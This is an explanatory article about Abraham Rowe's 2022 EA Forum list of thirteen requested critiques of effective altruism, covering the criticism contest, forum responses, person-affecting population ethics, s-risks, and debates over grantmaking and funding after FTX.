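# Abraham Rowe's 2022 list "Critiques of EA that I want to read" and what came of it

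## The post, the contest and the reception

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organizations that try to find and fund ways of doing the most good. Its members put money and working time into several broad fields, called cause areas, chiefly global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). Many people who work on existential risk are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Much of the movement's public argument takes place on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where readers' votes on posts and comments add up to a score called karma.

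Abraham Rowe's *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, posted on the EA Forum on 19 June 2022, set out thirteen criticisms of the movement that he hoped someone else would write. According to his Forum profile, Rowe was chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies which causes and projects deserve support, from 2020 to 2024. Before that he co-founded and directed Wild Animal Initiative, which backs research into the welfare of wild animals. He later became director of operations at GovAI, an AI governance organization, and now heads Fairer Fields, a nonprofit that works with farmers, companies and researchers on more humane agriculture.

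Rowe said in the first line that he was writing in a personal capacity. He warned that for many of the items he "wouldn't necessarily agree with the conclusions" of a finished critique, but he wanted the topics discussed and had not seen that happen. He had no time to write the pieces himself, and offered brief feedback or a page of notes to anyone who would.

### The contest

A prize contest prompted the list. *Announcing a contest*, published on 1 June by Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad (2022), invited anyone inside or outside the movement to submit critical work on the theory or practice of EA by 1 September. Vaintrob worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which handled the logistics. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund Regranting Program, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed that November.

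The organizers set aside $100,000. Winners would get $20,000, runners-up $5,000 and honorable mentions $1,000, and work likely to change the movement's course very significantly could win a further $100,000. Judges were to ask of each entry "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind" about something important. Vaintrob and colleagues expected good entries to be important, constructive, open about their reasoning and aware of existing replies. Entries should also focus on a small number of arguments about specific texts, choices or claims, and preferably be new, though no entry was expected to meet every criterion. At least two panelists would read each submission, and none could veto a winner. The panel included staff of CEA and of Open Philanthropy, a major EA funder, as well as academics and an independent blogger. Panelists were to step aside where they had a conflict of interest.

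The contest drew 341 submissions, and the judges awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them. Nobody won the $100,000 prize. The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two pieces on how the charity evaluator GiveWell models cost-effectiveness, and Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for an essay on population ethics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz received an honorable mention for an attack on the contest itself.

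### The thirteen requests

Rowe's post gives each request a heading and a handful of bullet points, in no particular order. Sorted by subject and cut to a line each, they are:

- Whose interests count, and how to reason about ethics
  - Defend person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for some particular person or people.
  - Explain why longtermists have sidelined s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.
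  - Challenge the unstated premise that ethics has to be logically consistent.
  - Argue that animal advocates, by concentrating on chickens, have mostly neglected the animals that matter most, such as fish and insects.
- Money and the organizations that live on it
  - Explore ways of distributing funds that do not leave the decisions to a few individuals.
  - Show how funders make EA charities harder to run than they need to be.
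  - Find more precise language than "room for more funding" for what a research or community-building group needs.
  - Ask whether grantmakers, who decide which projects receive a donor's money, drain other organizations of their best researchers.
  - Ask how a movement that changes so fast can support projects that take many years to show results.
- Life inside the movement, and its reach outside
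  - Acknowledge that people are fairly justified in fearing to criticize EA's leaders and norms.
  - Describe how it is getting socially harder to be in EA without being a longtermist.
  - Argue that EA puts too little effort into influencing funders and organizations outside it.
  - Treat with more suspicion the fact that everyone in EA finds the work interesting or fun.

None of the thirteen critiques Rowe requested is about AI risk as such. The one on s-risks comes closest, because Rowe argued there that if most future minds are digital, it is reasonable to take seriously the chance that very many of them will suffer. The contest did reward other people's criticism about AI. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of the Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for an essay that used the history of nuclear weapons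 to warn AI researchers against mistakenly believing they are in a race.

### How readers and judges took it

The post was popular on the Forum. It drew 85 comments and reached about 460 karma, compared with 276 for the contest announcement. The Forum's wiki entry *Criticism of effective altruism*, last edited in May 2025, lists the post as further reading alongside much longer critiques by Ben Kuhn and Michael Nielsen.

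The judges gave the list an honorable mention, worth $1,000. They liked that it raised many issues that could be quite serious, and that it had started more discussion. But they found the items vague and some unoriginal, and complained that the list didn't show which items mattered most.

How much these complaints count depends on what the list was for. Vaintrob and colleagues wrote their criteria for finished critiques, and a list of thirteen topics was bound to lack focus. The judges acknowledged that vagueness was natural in a list. The vagueness also varies between items. Rowe separates four things a charity might mean by "room for more funding", and he suggests four things to try under alternative funding, which gives a writer plenty to start from. The item on slow projects offers one remedy, endowments for charities, and little else.

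A judge who read 170 entries in that summer's contest wrote, in *What I learned from the criticism contest*, that most people make the same points, some of which go back to 2011. The judge left open whether the movement ignores its critics or the critics don't read each other. Including an old criticism on a wish list does harm only if somebody has already written it up well, since the next writer may waste a month repeating the work. Rowe had written, for example, that the community "pretty much universally" dismissed person-affecting views. David Reinstein, a commenter sympathetic to those views, called this much too strong and pointed to Forum posts defending them. Jack Malde, who was not sympathetic, linked further attempts. Rowe accepted the correction and narrowed the claim to EA's funders. A would-be author could therefore find the existing work, but only by reading the comments.

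The lack of a ranking is the more serious fault. Someone with ten weeks before the deadline and time for one essay had to choose between clarifying the vocabulary of charity budgets and defending a theory that Rowe said could change a fair number of longtermist priorities if it held up. The list gives both the same kind of heading, though they differ greatly in importance. Any ranking would have been a guess, but a useful one, because Rowe had worked in and around EA organizations since about 2016.

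One commenter, saulius, suggested that some of the criticisms might be more useful if reframed as opportunities. For example, "EA is neglecting trying to influence non-EA organizations" would become a suggestion that EAs could try to influence them more, which would give founders a project to start without putting anyone on the defensive. Rowe agreed entirely and added that most good critiques should probably end in a change. The reframing works well for the items on funding and outreach, but less well for the item on fear of speaking out, because the people with the power to change things first have to accept that the fear is justified.

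On the last day of the contest, Peter Wildeford, a colleague of Rowe's at Rethink Priorities who was also writing in a personal capacity, published *21 criticisms of EA I'm thinking about* (2022), a list of bullet points that he described as "similar to Abraham's style". Several of his points overlap with Rowe's: that longtermists ignore s-risks too much, that one need not be a negative utilitarian (someone who gives overriding weight to reducing suffering) to care about s-risks, and that EA is unprepared for computers that could create billions of digital minds. Wildeford wrote that he had chosen the points for novelty, that they were not necessarily the most important ones, and that in many cases the right response might be to ignore the criticism and carry on.

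Wildeford opened with a complaint that applies to both lists. When he criticizes a particular project or tactic, he says, people reply that this leaves EA as a philosophy untouched and that "we can just change X", but then X doesn't change. If he is right, well-written critiques will not do much by themselves, and the outcome to look for after any of Rowe's requests is whether some organization acted differently.

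### The request for leftist critiques

Erin Braid wrote the highest-scoring comment under Rowe's post, with 152 karma. Braid wanted rigorous versions of leftist critiques, which Rowe had left out, translated as far as possible into EA's own vocabulary. Braid wrote that "Bednets are colonialism" was infuriating and hard to engage with, and that it would be easier to discuss the claim that rich Westerners have a poor record of helping poor people in Africa, so one should start from skepticism.

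The replies show why this is hard to supply. Charles He pointed out that Braid's imaginary examples sounded almost exactly like classical conservative arguments about aid. Guy Raveh doubted that one can fully separate a vocabulary from the ideology behind it, and thought it unfair to expect outsiders to speak like insiders. Ulrik Horn noted that the best-placed critics are probably academics, who need to publish and so have to build on the literature of their own fields. Rowe liked the request and sketched some candidates, including the arguments that welfare has several dimensions which a cost per life saved leaves out, and that some changes are worth paying for even though they are slow, expensive and indirect. He also saw the main obstacle, which is that much of the left isn't utilitarian, so its critiques may not get much of a hearing in EA unless utilitarianism itself is open to debate.

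Ten weeks later, on 31 August, a user called TheOtherHannah answered in the thread with a link to a contest entry. *Red-teaming contest* (TheOtherHannah, TJPHutton and colleagues, 2022) tested two familiar accusations, that EA is too homogeneous and that its power structures resemble colonial ones, on cases from global health. Its four authors, members of the EA group in Wellington, New Zealand, gave a confidence level and a rough effect size for each conclusion, which is the kind of translation Braid had in mind.

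Their main case is GiveWell's "moral weights", the values it uses to compare good outcomes, such as saving a life and raising a household's income. GiveWell had been using the median of its own staff's answers. In 2019 it paid the research firm IDinsight to ask people in Ghana and Kenya, from the populations its charities serve, what they would choose. Respondents valued averting a death 1.7 times as much as the median staff member did. The extra value they placed on the life of a child under five over an older person's was 4.9 times the staff figure. Such gaps can change which charity looks best, because vitamin A supplements mostly reach younger children and deworming mostly reaches older ones.

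GiveWell did move its weights somewhat towards health, but its 2020 formula based 60 percent of them on donors' views, 10 percent on earlier staff weights, and 30 percent on years of life lost, a standard health measure that also stood in for the survey. TheOtherHannah and colleagues observed that donors' blind spots are presumably at least as large as the staff's. They asked GiveWell to commit publicly to a timeline for learning more about what recipients want, and to reconsider using a single set of weights for communities that may well differ.

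This argument doesn't depend on leftist premises. If the aim is to benefit people and the model is wrong about what they value, the money does less good than it could, which should concern a utilitarian. The evidence for the argument is weaker than the ratios suggest. The survey let people place an infinite money value on a life, and they may have given the answers they thought proper. GiveWell also calculated that the results would not change its grants in the near term. The paper reports all this and rates the practical effect as probably small.

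Their other cases are meant to show that insiders design better programs. In October 2021 only 49 percent of Māori had received two doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, against 72 percent of everyone eligible in New Zealand. After the government gave Māori health providers more money, Māori vaccinations grew by 54.7 percent in about two months, twice the national rate. Some of that gap would probably have closed anyway, because the Māori figure started lower and the rollout went by age, which delayed vaccination for Māori, a younger population. Suvita, an EA charity that promotes childhood vaccination in India, has a co-founder who grew up there. But its method of spreading information through well-connected villagers drew on both a randomized trial and local knowledge, so the insider's contribution is hard to judge.

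GiveWell replied the same day. Miranda Kaplan, a communications associate, thanked the authors, said that critiques of the moral weights were especially welcome, and shared the post internally. The entry won no prize, but one judge, a self-described leftist and non-consequentialist, called it highly under-rated and thought it should have won at least $5,000. The judge still found ideological criticism the weakest category in the contest, and would have liked well-informed socialist or anarchist pieces written in terms EAs could appreciate. That seems right. TheOtherHannah and colleagues described their case against GiveWell as a nitpick rather than a fundamental disagreement, so Braid got a rigorous critique translated into EA terms, but only a mildly leftist one.

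### Tracing a critique back to the post

A later piece on one of Rowe's thirteen subjects can be linked to his post if its author cites the post or announced the work in the comments under it. Sharing a subject is not enough to show a link, and neither a citation nor an announcement alone shows that the post caused the work.

Links to Rowe's post can overstate its influence. A mirror copy of *Critiques of EA that I want to read* lists eleven posts and five comments that link to it, dated from June 2022 to October 2024, but these include a monthly newsletter and the announcement of the contest's winners. Work announced in the post's comments wasn't necessarily prompted by it either. Four days after Rowe posted, the philosopher Michael Plant described in the comments several critiques he had under way, including a review of how Open Philanthropy chooses between causes. The review later won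 an honorable mention, but Plant had said in the same comment that it was already written. TheOtherHannah's link is also ambiguous, because "a post along these lines" could mean either that Braid's comment inspired the entry or that its author came across the comment after finishing it.

A shared subject is even weaker evidence, because hundreds of people were writing criticism of EA that summer with prize money on offer, and some would have chosen Rowe's topics without seeing his list.

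## Future people, digital minds and farmed insects

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future people from ever existing. Longtermists usually base their case for reducing existential risk on the loss of future people, because it is so much larger. On a person-affecting view, only the deaths count, because never coming into existence is bad for no one. Rowe found this intuition compelling and asked for a strong defense of it, or for a version that deals with the known objections. He expected that the EA community would not change course even if it got one.

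A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, a trillion more will live later if humanity survives, and a donor can spend $1 billion on lowering the chance of extinction. Multiplying the reduction in risk by the number of people gives the expected number of lives saved. The table shows the results for two guesses about how much the $1 billion would reduce the risk.

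| Cut in extinction risk for $1 billion | Lives saved, counting people now alive | Cost per life | Lives saved, counting future people too | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 | 100.8 million | about $10 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 | about 1 million | about $1,000 |

For comparison, Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, used GiveWell's estimate that global health charities save a life for $4,500. If the billion dollars buys the larger cut in extinction risk, that is the better use of the money whether or not future people count. If it buys the smaller cut, a donor who counts only living people does about 28 times better with global health, while one who also counts future people should still choose extinction risk. Nobody knows which cut is closer to the truth. The case for reducing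 extinction risk holds even under very pessimistic guesses if future people count, but not on a person-affecting view.

A trillion is a modest figure compared with the one in *It's Good To Create Happy People*, an essay defending the opposite view, which puts the possible number at 10^52 or more. The calculations also treat creating a happy life as worth as much as preventing a death. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had very mixed feelings about that in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, but he thought the risks from advanced AI were big and neglected enough to work on anyway.

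### Lifland's test

Eli Lifland's entry, which won an honorable mention, tested a claim then popular on the Forum that the case for reducing existential risk needn't mention future generations, because the catastrophe would kill everyone we know. He found it suspicious that the same cause should take priority whether or not future people count. So he estimated the cost of saving a life, or the equivalent in animal welfare, counting only current lives. His estimates were $375 for reducing AI risk, $450 for animal welfare, $1,000 for reducing biological risk, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for global health. The AI figure assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, saving 8 million expected lives for $3 billion.

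Lifland thought these numbers were so rough that he treated even a tenfold or hundredfold difference as a tie. He concluded that making existential risk a strong priority may require caring about future people.

The judges felt Lifland made the point too strongly for numbers this fragile. The paper he used for biological risk implied a cost of $104,167 per life and called its estimate conservative, so he picked a figure a hundred times more favorable. He meant to assume the same difficulty for nuclear war, but used a figure only ten times more favorable. If he had treated the two alike, his estimated cost per life would have been about eight times lower for preventing nuclear war than for work on biological risk. That would have helped his argument, since a nuclear war would usually leave survivors and so matters relatively more to someone who ignores future generations.

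Most of the corrections from Lifland's commenters also support his conclusion, which is more secure than his numbers. The people now alive will age and die over a century, so if only they count, a late catastrophe would take few years of life. His range for existential risk work in general, $125 to $1,250, came from a proposed funding threshold, which doesn't show that any project meets it. Returns should also fall as spending grows. One commenter guessed that the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion to remove and the next $100 billion or more. Above $234 billion per point, the work would save lives less cheaply than GiveWell's top charities.

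### Malde against St Jules

Person-affecting views also give surprising answers in cases that don't involve extinction. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) explains that almost any action soon changes which people are conceived. If we wreck the climate, the people living in two hundred years won't be the same people who would have lived under a cleaner policy. Provided their lives are still worth living, we have made none of them worse off. This is the non-identity problem. Jack Malde, commenting under Rowe's post, called it the most common objection to person-affecting views, since most people think that not caring about climate change is a mistake. A starker case is someone who buries millions of landmines set to explode in two centuries. The victims might owe their existence to the burying, but hardly anyone thinks that makes it acceptable.

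Malde's other main argument doesn't require anyone to reject person-affecting views. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord have argued that someone unsure which moral theory is correct should weigh each one by multiplying what is at stake on it by the chance that it is true. For the larger cut in the table, a donor who gives only a 1 percent chance to the total view, on which extra happy lives make the world better, would still add a million expected lives to the 800,000. With 10^52 future people, the total view would determine the result at almost any credence. Malde concluded that a defender of person-affecting views must find a flaw in this reasoning, justify giving the total view practically no credence, or reject this way of handling moral uncertainty. He thought the last was the most promising option.

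Michael St Jules took it up, admitting that he hadn't yet read the paper. He made three objections:

- The method needs a common scale for different theories, and any choice of scale looks arbitrary.
- It proves too much. On some theories, certain harms outweigh any number of lesser ones, and those theories would swamp the total view just as the total view swamps its rivals.
- Maximizing an unlimited quantity of value leaves a person open to "money pumps", series of trades that each look acceptable but add up to a sure loss.

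Malde replied that both views add up welfare and differ only in whether a new life counts, so comparing them isn't hard. For theories further apart, he proposed rough categories such as "very bad" or "astronomically bad". St Jules answered that killing half of humanity would also be in or near the worst category on a person-affecting view, so the total view outweighs it only if one uses numbers instead of categories. He gave the example of two theories that disagree on how much pleasure matters relative to suffering. One can hold the weight of suffering fixed and say that the second theory counts pleasure for less, or hold the weight of pleasure fixed and say that it counts suffering for more. Nothing in either theory determines which weight to hold fixed, and the choice changes the result.

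St Jules seems right about moral theories in general, but an obvious way to put these two on the same scale is to count the death of a living person equally on both. A donor can reject this scale, but would then need some other way to decide under uncertainty.

They also disagreed about whether the case for AI safety work would hold after a change of view. Malde thought it would, because AI could cause suffering on a vast scale as well as extinction, and because making AI serve human interests seems good on any ethical view. St Jules expected the focus to shift significantly, because extinction matters less on views that count the misery of future beings but not their happiness, especially if animals are included. Some current safety work might then be of doubtful value. Malde asked for a write-up, and acknowledged that AI aligned with human interests wouldn't be enough if humans don't care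 about animals or artificial minds. St Jules pointed to the research agendas of two groups that work on s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. Rowe was less sure that the view would change priorities among longtermists than that it would affect the choice between longtermist work and everything else.

### Gloor's answer

A week after Rowe posted, Lukas Gloor commented that he was working on a defense of person-affecting views. His contest entry, *Population Ethics without Axiology* (2022), won a prize.

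Arguments about population ethics usually assume there is a correct axiology, or theory of what is good in itself. Gloor denies this and holds that things are good only in relation to somebody's interests and goals. This view gives fairly clear guidance when we know who exists and what they want. It gives much less when our choice determines who will exist, because existing people want certain things from the future, possible people would want certain things from their creators, and no objective standard ranks one set of wants above the other.

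Gloor then separates two kinds of morality. Minimal morality is "don't be a jerk", and it applies whatever else a person cares about. Ambitious morality is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing, and he thinks it has several defensible versions, much as a sprinter and a marathon runner can both be fit. He imagines possible people at a court hearing. They can complain about any creator who makes minds that will regret being born, or who puts them in poor circumstances when better ones were easy to provide. They can also appeal to a creator who already wants to benefit them, but their appeals conflict. One would accept some risk of a bad life to raise the chance of a good one, while another would rather not exist than run that risk.

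On Gloor's account, an altruist with a person-affecting view focuses on people who exist or are sure to exist, and owes merely possible people only minimal morality. Critics object that such views can't tell us what is best for new people. Gloor replies that some vagueness about new people is to be expected, because this altruist has already decided to put others first.

Gloor is less successful with the non-identity problem. Suppose someone creates Cynthia, who will have a mediocre life, when they could have created Ali, who would have had a great one. Gloor suggests that this choice shows too little concern for new people as a group, even though it doesn't harm Cynthia. He calls the approach promising but admits he has no satisfying answer yet.

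The judges liked the piece's ambition but found it very abstract and at times speculative. They also wanted some discussion of whether Gloor's framing would help people relate to EA's ideas in a healthier way. A bigger limitation for Rowe's purposes is that Gloor argues only that person-affecting views are permissible, not that they are correct, so a funder who prefers the total view need not change anything. Gloor thinks all but the strongest forms of longtermism remain defensible, though he advises longtermists to admit that there may be no objective answer and to ask how much other people care about the long-run future.

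### Plant's promised defense, and Bostrom's use of the view

Michael Plant told Rowe's readers that he was preparing a defense of person-affecting views, first as a blog post and eventually as an academic paper, with expected support from the Forethought Foundation. The closest thing he has published is a book review, partly funded by a Forethought grant. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) objects to MacAskill's premise that future people count. He writes that nearly all people of the far future are hypothetical, because whether they exist depends on what we do, and that it is unclear how one can benefit or harm somebody who may never exist. He also uses the non-identity problem to support his objection. If a policy means that Bob will live instead of Angela, he argues, it isn't better for either of them, so we can only swap some future people for others, not make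 their lives go better.

This states the view clearly, but it accepts the conclusion that Malde found absurd and doesn't explain how to live with it. The Happier Lives Institute's *Dr Michael Plant full bio* lists the review among his selected publications, but no separate paper defending person-affecting views.

Other philosophers have continued the argument. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes that the suffering in a life can require us not to create it, while its happiness can permit us to create it but never require us to. He argues that this solves the non-identity problem. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to argue that these views either face the same kinds of problems as their rivals or turn out not to be very person-affecting. In a Forum post, *My favourite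 arguments against person-affecting views*, Thornley, writing as EJT (2024), says that EA probably spends far too much on existential risk if the views are true and far too little if they are false.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since applied the person-affecting stance to AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people matter. Since all of them will otherwise die, he compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even when the risk of catastrophe is as high as 97 percent. If failure means immediate death, a 3 percent chance of success breaks even once success makes the rest of a person's life about 33 times longer.

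That model ignores how the benefits are distributed and whether each extra year is worth as much as the last, and Bostrom says it doesn't show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His more complicated models address some of these points. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper loosely as support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but he thought it might be one part of a more plausible view. He had also set aside the impersonal perspective, which favors minimizing existential risk. Malde and St Jules had asked whether AI safety would remain a priority on a person-affecting view. Bostrom's models suggest that safety still matters a great deal to people now alive, but that a long delay is hard to justify to those who would die during it.

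### S-risks and digital minds

Part of the longtermist case rests on preventing future suffering, not on future happiness. On many person-affecting views, it is still bad to create someone whose life will be miserable, and s-risks involve enormous numbers of such lives. To support his argument about digital minds, Rowe linked to one EA leader's estimate of about an 80 percent chance that a large share of future minds will be digital. But he wrote that few organizations took the possibility of mass digital suffering seriously, and that major grantmakers and community-building groups didn't seem to represent it.

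Rowe suspected that people associate s-risks with strong negative utilitarianism and dismiss both together. In the comments, evelynciara, who called herself a regular utilitarian, found this plausible. She had come to think s-risks were important and neglected without accepting negative utilitarianism. Another explanation for the neglect is that it's hard to know what to do about s-risks. People have a fair idea of how to make a pandemic less likely, for example by preventing dangerous biological research. It is much harder to predict what would improve the treatment of minds that don't yet exist. But Rowe asked only for more exploration and more open discussion, and this difficulty is no reason to refuse that.

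Jacy Reese Anthis's essay *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, which links to Rowe's post, questioned whether a future with humanity in it will be good overall, as much work on extinction assumes. A winning essay described in *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition Winners* argued that no amount of happiness elsewhere can justify creating some extreme forms of suffering, and that if so, longtermists should turn from maximizing future happiness to preventing s-risks.

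EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, has since closed its Long-Term Future Fund and launched a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will focus mainly on technical AI safety and governance, but it will also consider work on whether the future flourishes.

### Does ethics have to be consistent?

People in EA often argue by showing someone that two of their moral beliefs conflict and asking them to give one up. Rowe found no particularly good reason to think that ethics must be consistent. He suggested that our demand for consistency might come from something unrelated to morality, such as the structure of human languages. He thought the question mattered more for EA than for academic philosophy because EA acts on ideas that elsewhere remain thought experiments, such as bets with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

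Rowe expected the doubt to be most troubling for moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. A commenter, antimonyanthony, argued the opposite, since one would expect moral facts to be consistent. Rowe replied that the facts might follow a logic different from ours, or no consistent rules at all. But his spouse had made the same objection to a draft, and he conceded that two smart people disagreeing with him was good evidence against relying on his intuition.

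Spencer Greenberg's *Tensions between moral anti-realism and effective altruism*, which won an honorable mention, is close to this subject but doesn't meet Rowe's request. Greenberg argues that denying any objective moral truth is in tension with feeling bound to maximize everyone's welfare. This argument relies on consistency, the standard Rowe wanted someone to question. The judges liked how the paper drew out a possible contradiction but found its conclusion a little vague.

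Gloor comes closer to answering Rowe, though almost in passing. Under his minimal morality, creating a perfect life and creating a merely good one are equally neutral, although the perfect life is better for whoever lives it. He accepts that such judgments tend to break standard rules of consistent ranking, such as the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. He argues that this is fine for a morality that isn't trying to produce the greatest benefit. But the money pump that St Jules raised against the total view is a worry here too, because a person with circular preferences can also trade their way to a loss. Gloor's defense covers only the creation of new people, and a full answer to Rowe would need a way to tell when inconsistency is harmful.

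### The neglected animals

Rowe's complaint about animal advocacy is more practical. For several years the movement had focused mostly on improving conditions for laying hens and broilers, the chickens raised for meat. He granted that this had probably looked most promising at the time, partly because animal advocates were already working on welfare reforms. But he thought the movement might have missed chances to do a lot of good for fish, insects and wild animals, even allowing for the cost of founding new organizations. In particular, he predicted that a decade without work on insect farming could become one of the movement's largest regrets. Large organizations still planned to concentrate on hens and broilers over the next few years.

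Rowe had researched insects himself at Rethink Priorities. In June 2022, Ren Springlea asked in the comments how other advocates could help the group's Insect Welfare Project. Wildeford answered that the group most wanted a strong candidate to work on it full-time, and that donations would help because money for such work was harder to find than for other things in EA.

Whether Rowe is right depends heavily on how much weight an insect or a fish should get relative to a chicken, and estimates based on such weights are shaky. Lifland warned that his own figure for animal welfare was very sensitive to them. In the contest's prize-winning critique of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, an anonymous author leaned the other way from Rowe, arguing that the organization underrates welfare reforms. Insect farming is still probably Rowe's best example, because it is easier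 to influence how an industry treats animals before it has built most of its farms.

His requests also conflict here. As one of Lifland's commenters pointed out, farmed chickens live from about 40 days to two years. A campaign to get hens out of cages therefore mostly helps birds that hatch after the donor has paid for it. If only animals already alive count, both the campaign and work on short-lived insects achieve almost nothing. According to *Person-affecting views may be dominated*, Plant had used a person-affecting view years earlier to favor helping long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs, over chickens and ants.

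## Who decides where the money goes

In practice, whoever holds the money settles disagreements like these. Many people in EA believe that groups make better decisions than individuals, yet, as Rowe pointed out, the movement relied on a small number of individuals to choose its grants. He suggested four things to try:

- Divide money among cause areas by how many people give to each, or by donors' averaged priorities, instead of by how much they give.
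- Run projects like one called Donation Democracy on a larger scale.
- Have large groups of donors agree on grants by consensus, which he expected to improve the average grant but to rule out some unusual good ones.
- Have grantmakers go looking for promising ideas.

Denis Drescher added "impact markets" in the comments. Investors would pay for projects up front, and a year or two later funders would reward the investors whose projects had worked. Funders would only have to judge results, while investors took the risk of picking badly. Drescher's group was already running a first version, with money from FTX's regranting program.

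### When each funder waits for the other

Rowe thought EA's funders were vastly better to deal with than funders elsewhere, but he had several complaints. One was that they sometimes "play 5d chess with each other". If one funder pays for something that another would have covered, the other has that money left to spend elsewhere, so each has a reason to hold back. Suppose a charity needs $300,000 for a project that two funders both want to happen. Each expects the other to pay most of the cost and offers $100,000. The charity ends up $100,000 short, although either funder might have paid the difference if it had known about the shortfall.

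Rowe also complained that funders often don't make clear how long their funding will last, and that getting money depends on relationships, which are harder to build for outsiders who don't know EA's vocabulary. He thought funders should worry less about what other funders are doing and make longer grants.

A grantmaker who posts as calebp doubted much of this. He wasn't aware of funders often holding back, at least among EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and FTX, and thought it reasonable not to pay for a project that already had the money. Rowe replied that he had seen funders say they wanted a whole project to go ahead but would pay only part of the cost, because somebody else would probably cover the rest. Nobody did, and the charity had to ask again. He knew of about two such cases, and someone at another organization had messaged him about recognizing the problem. He didn't think the funders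 did it on purpose.

Two cases aren't enough to show how common this is. But calebp wasn't well placed to notice it either, because a funder sees only its own decision, not the total that the charity sees.

calebp could think of many people who knew funders well and still got no funding. That shows a connection doesn't guarantee a grant, but not whether a stranger with an equally good project is less likely to get one. Rowe had once encouraged a promising project from outside EA to apply to a funder, which turned it down. He then pitched the project himself, and the funder changed its mind. Rowe gave this as an example of the importance of vocabulary, because the application hadn't used EA terms, but he allowed that the funder may simply have trusted his judgment. If so, the example is better evidence for his complaint about relationships.

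They were closer to agreement on the length of grants. He accepted that the complaint had some truth and asked whether longer funding, conditional on meeting certain goals, would help. Rowe agreed that funders can have good reasons not to commit for long periods.

### Four meanings of "room for more funding"

GiveWell-style evaluators use "room for more funding" to mean the extra money a charity could use while staying about as cost-effective as it is now. This makes sense for a charity that hands out bednets. A research group has no comparable unit of output, but donors ask it the same question, and Rowe listed four things the group's answer might mean. The sums below are made up and assume a group that now spends $2 million a year.

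| What the group may mean | Its answer |
|---|---|
| What it needs to keep going for another year at its current level | $2 million |
| What it could imagine spending over the next year | $3 million |
| What it could imagine spending over five years | $20 million |
| What a reasonable plan would cost over three years | $8 million |

All four answers are honest, but a donor who hears $2 million from one group and $20 million from another may conclude that the second needs ten times as much, when the two groups answered different questions. Donors could avoid much of this problem by asking what the money is for and how long it should last.

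GiveWell's sense of the term is hard to apply even to charities with countable results. Rethink Priorities wanted to know how many hens an extra dollar would help at The Humane League, which campaigns against cages, but the best figures it could find were averages for past spending. It cut one of its two estimates by 70 percent to allow for lower returns on new money, and called the size of the cut a rough guess.

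### Losing researchers and losing patience

Rowe suspected that jobs at grantmakers had the highest status in EA and, apart from some technical roles, the best pay. If so, the best researchers end up deciding whether to approve particular grants when they might have done more exploratory work, and others can't learn from their reasoning because grantmakers tend to keep it private. He acknowledged that this also leads to better grants.

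Calebp doubted that people would turn down leading AI safety groups to work at Open Philanthropy for the status, and noted that most grantmakers have small teams. Rowe agreed, and said he worried more about promising organizations with less prestige. That narrower concern is more plausible, because a small grantmaker can do little damage to a whole field by hiring one person, but a charity with five researchers would be hurt by losing its best one.

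The fifth request was about patience. Wild animal welfare, the field Rowe helped to start, is an example of slow work. In 2024 he guessed in *abrahamrowe's Quick takes*, his page of short posts, that large-scale ways to help wild animals were 10 to 15 years off. He had previously expected them in 2050 or later. A project like that may need ten yearly funding renewals before it has much to show. If its main funder has a 90 percent chance of renewing each time, the chance of getting all ten is about 35 percent.

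Rowe suggested an endowment as the remedy. Leaving aside inflation and investment returns, a group that spends $1 million a year would need $10 million at the start to cover a decade. Few funders offer this, probably because they would give up the power to stop funding the work if it went badly. A long grant with conditions, which calebp suggested, would keep some of that power, but the conditions would have to be tied to intermediate steps such as published papers, because the final results come too late to check.

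### After FTX

FTX collapsed five months after Rowe posted his list. He had praised FTX's regranting program as a good counterexample to grantmaking by a few people, though he thought it only slightly increased the number of people who decide. The program gave more people a say over grants, but the money still came from one source, so charities were no safer when it failed. A contest entry on conflicts of interest over money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had won no prize.

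Rowe had come close to leaving EA in April 2022, near the height of FTX's giving. He later called FTX's collapse obviously awful but admitted feeling some relief, and he worried that so few of the movement's leaders had changed afterwards. The Forum post *Bringing back earning to give* assumed that money was again one of EA's main bottlenecks.

*A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (Rowe, 2023) proposed spreading the risk by having many more people earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Each would give roughly $1,000 to $25,000 a year. Rowe had started Utility Farm, which later became part of Wild Animal Initiative, while earning a salary of around $35,000 and spending perhaps $300 a month of his own money. A gift of about $500 let Utility Farm buy supplies or hire a contractor. By 2018 it had around 50 supporters, and losing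 the largest would have been disappointing but not catastrophic. When he wrote the piece, Rowe was at an organization with about 100 times the revenue, but it felt less secure, because at many large EA charities one to three donors supply more than 95 percent of the budget.

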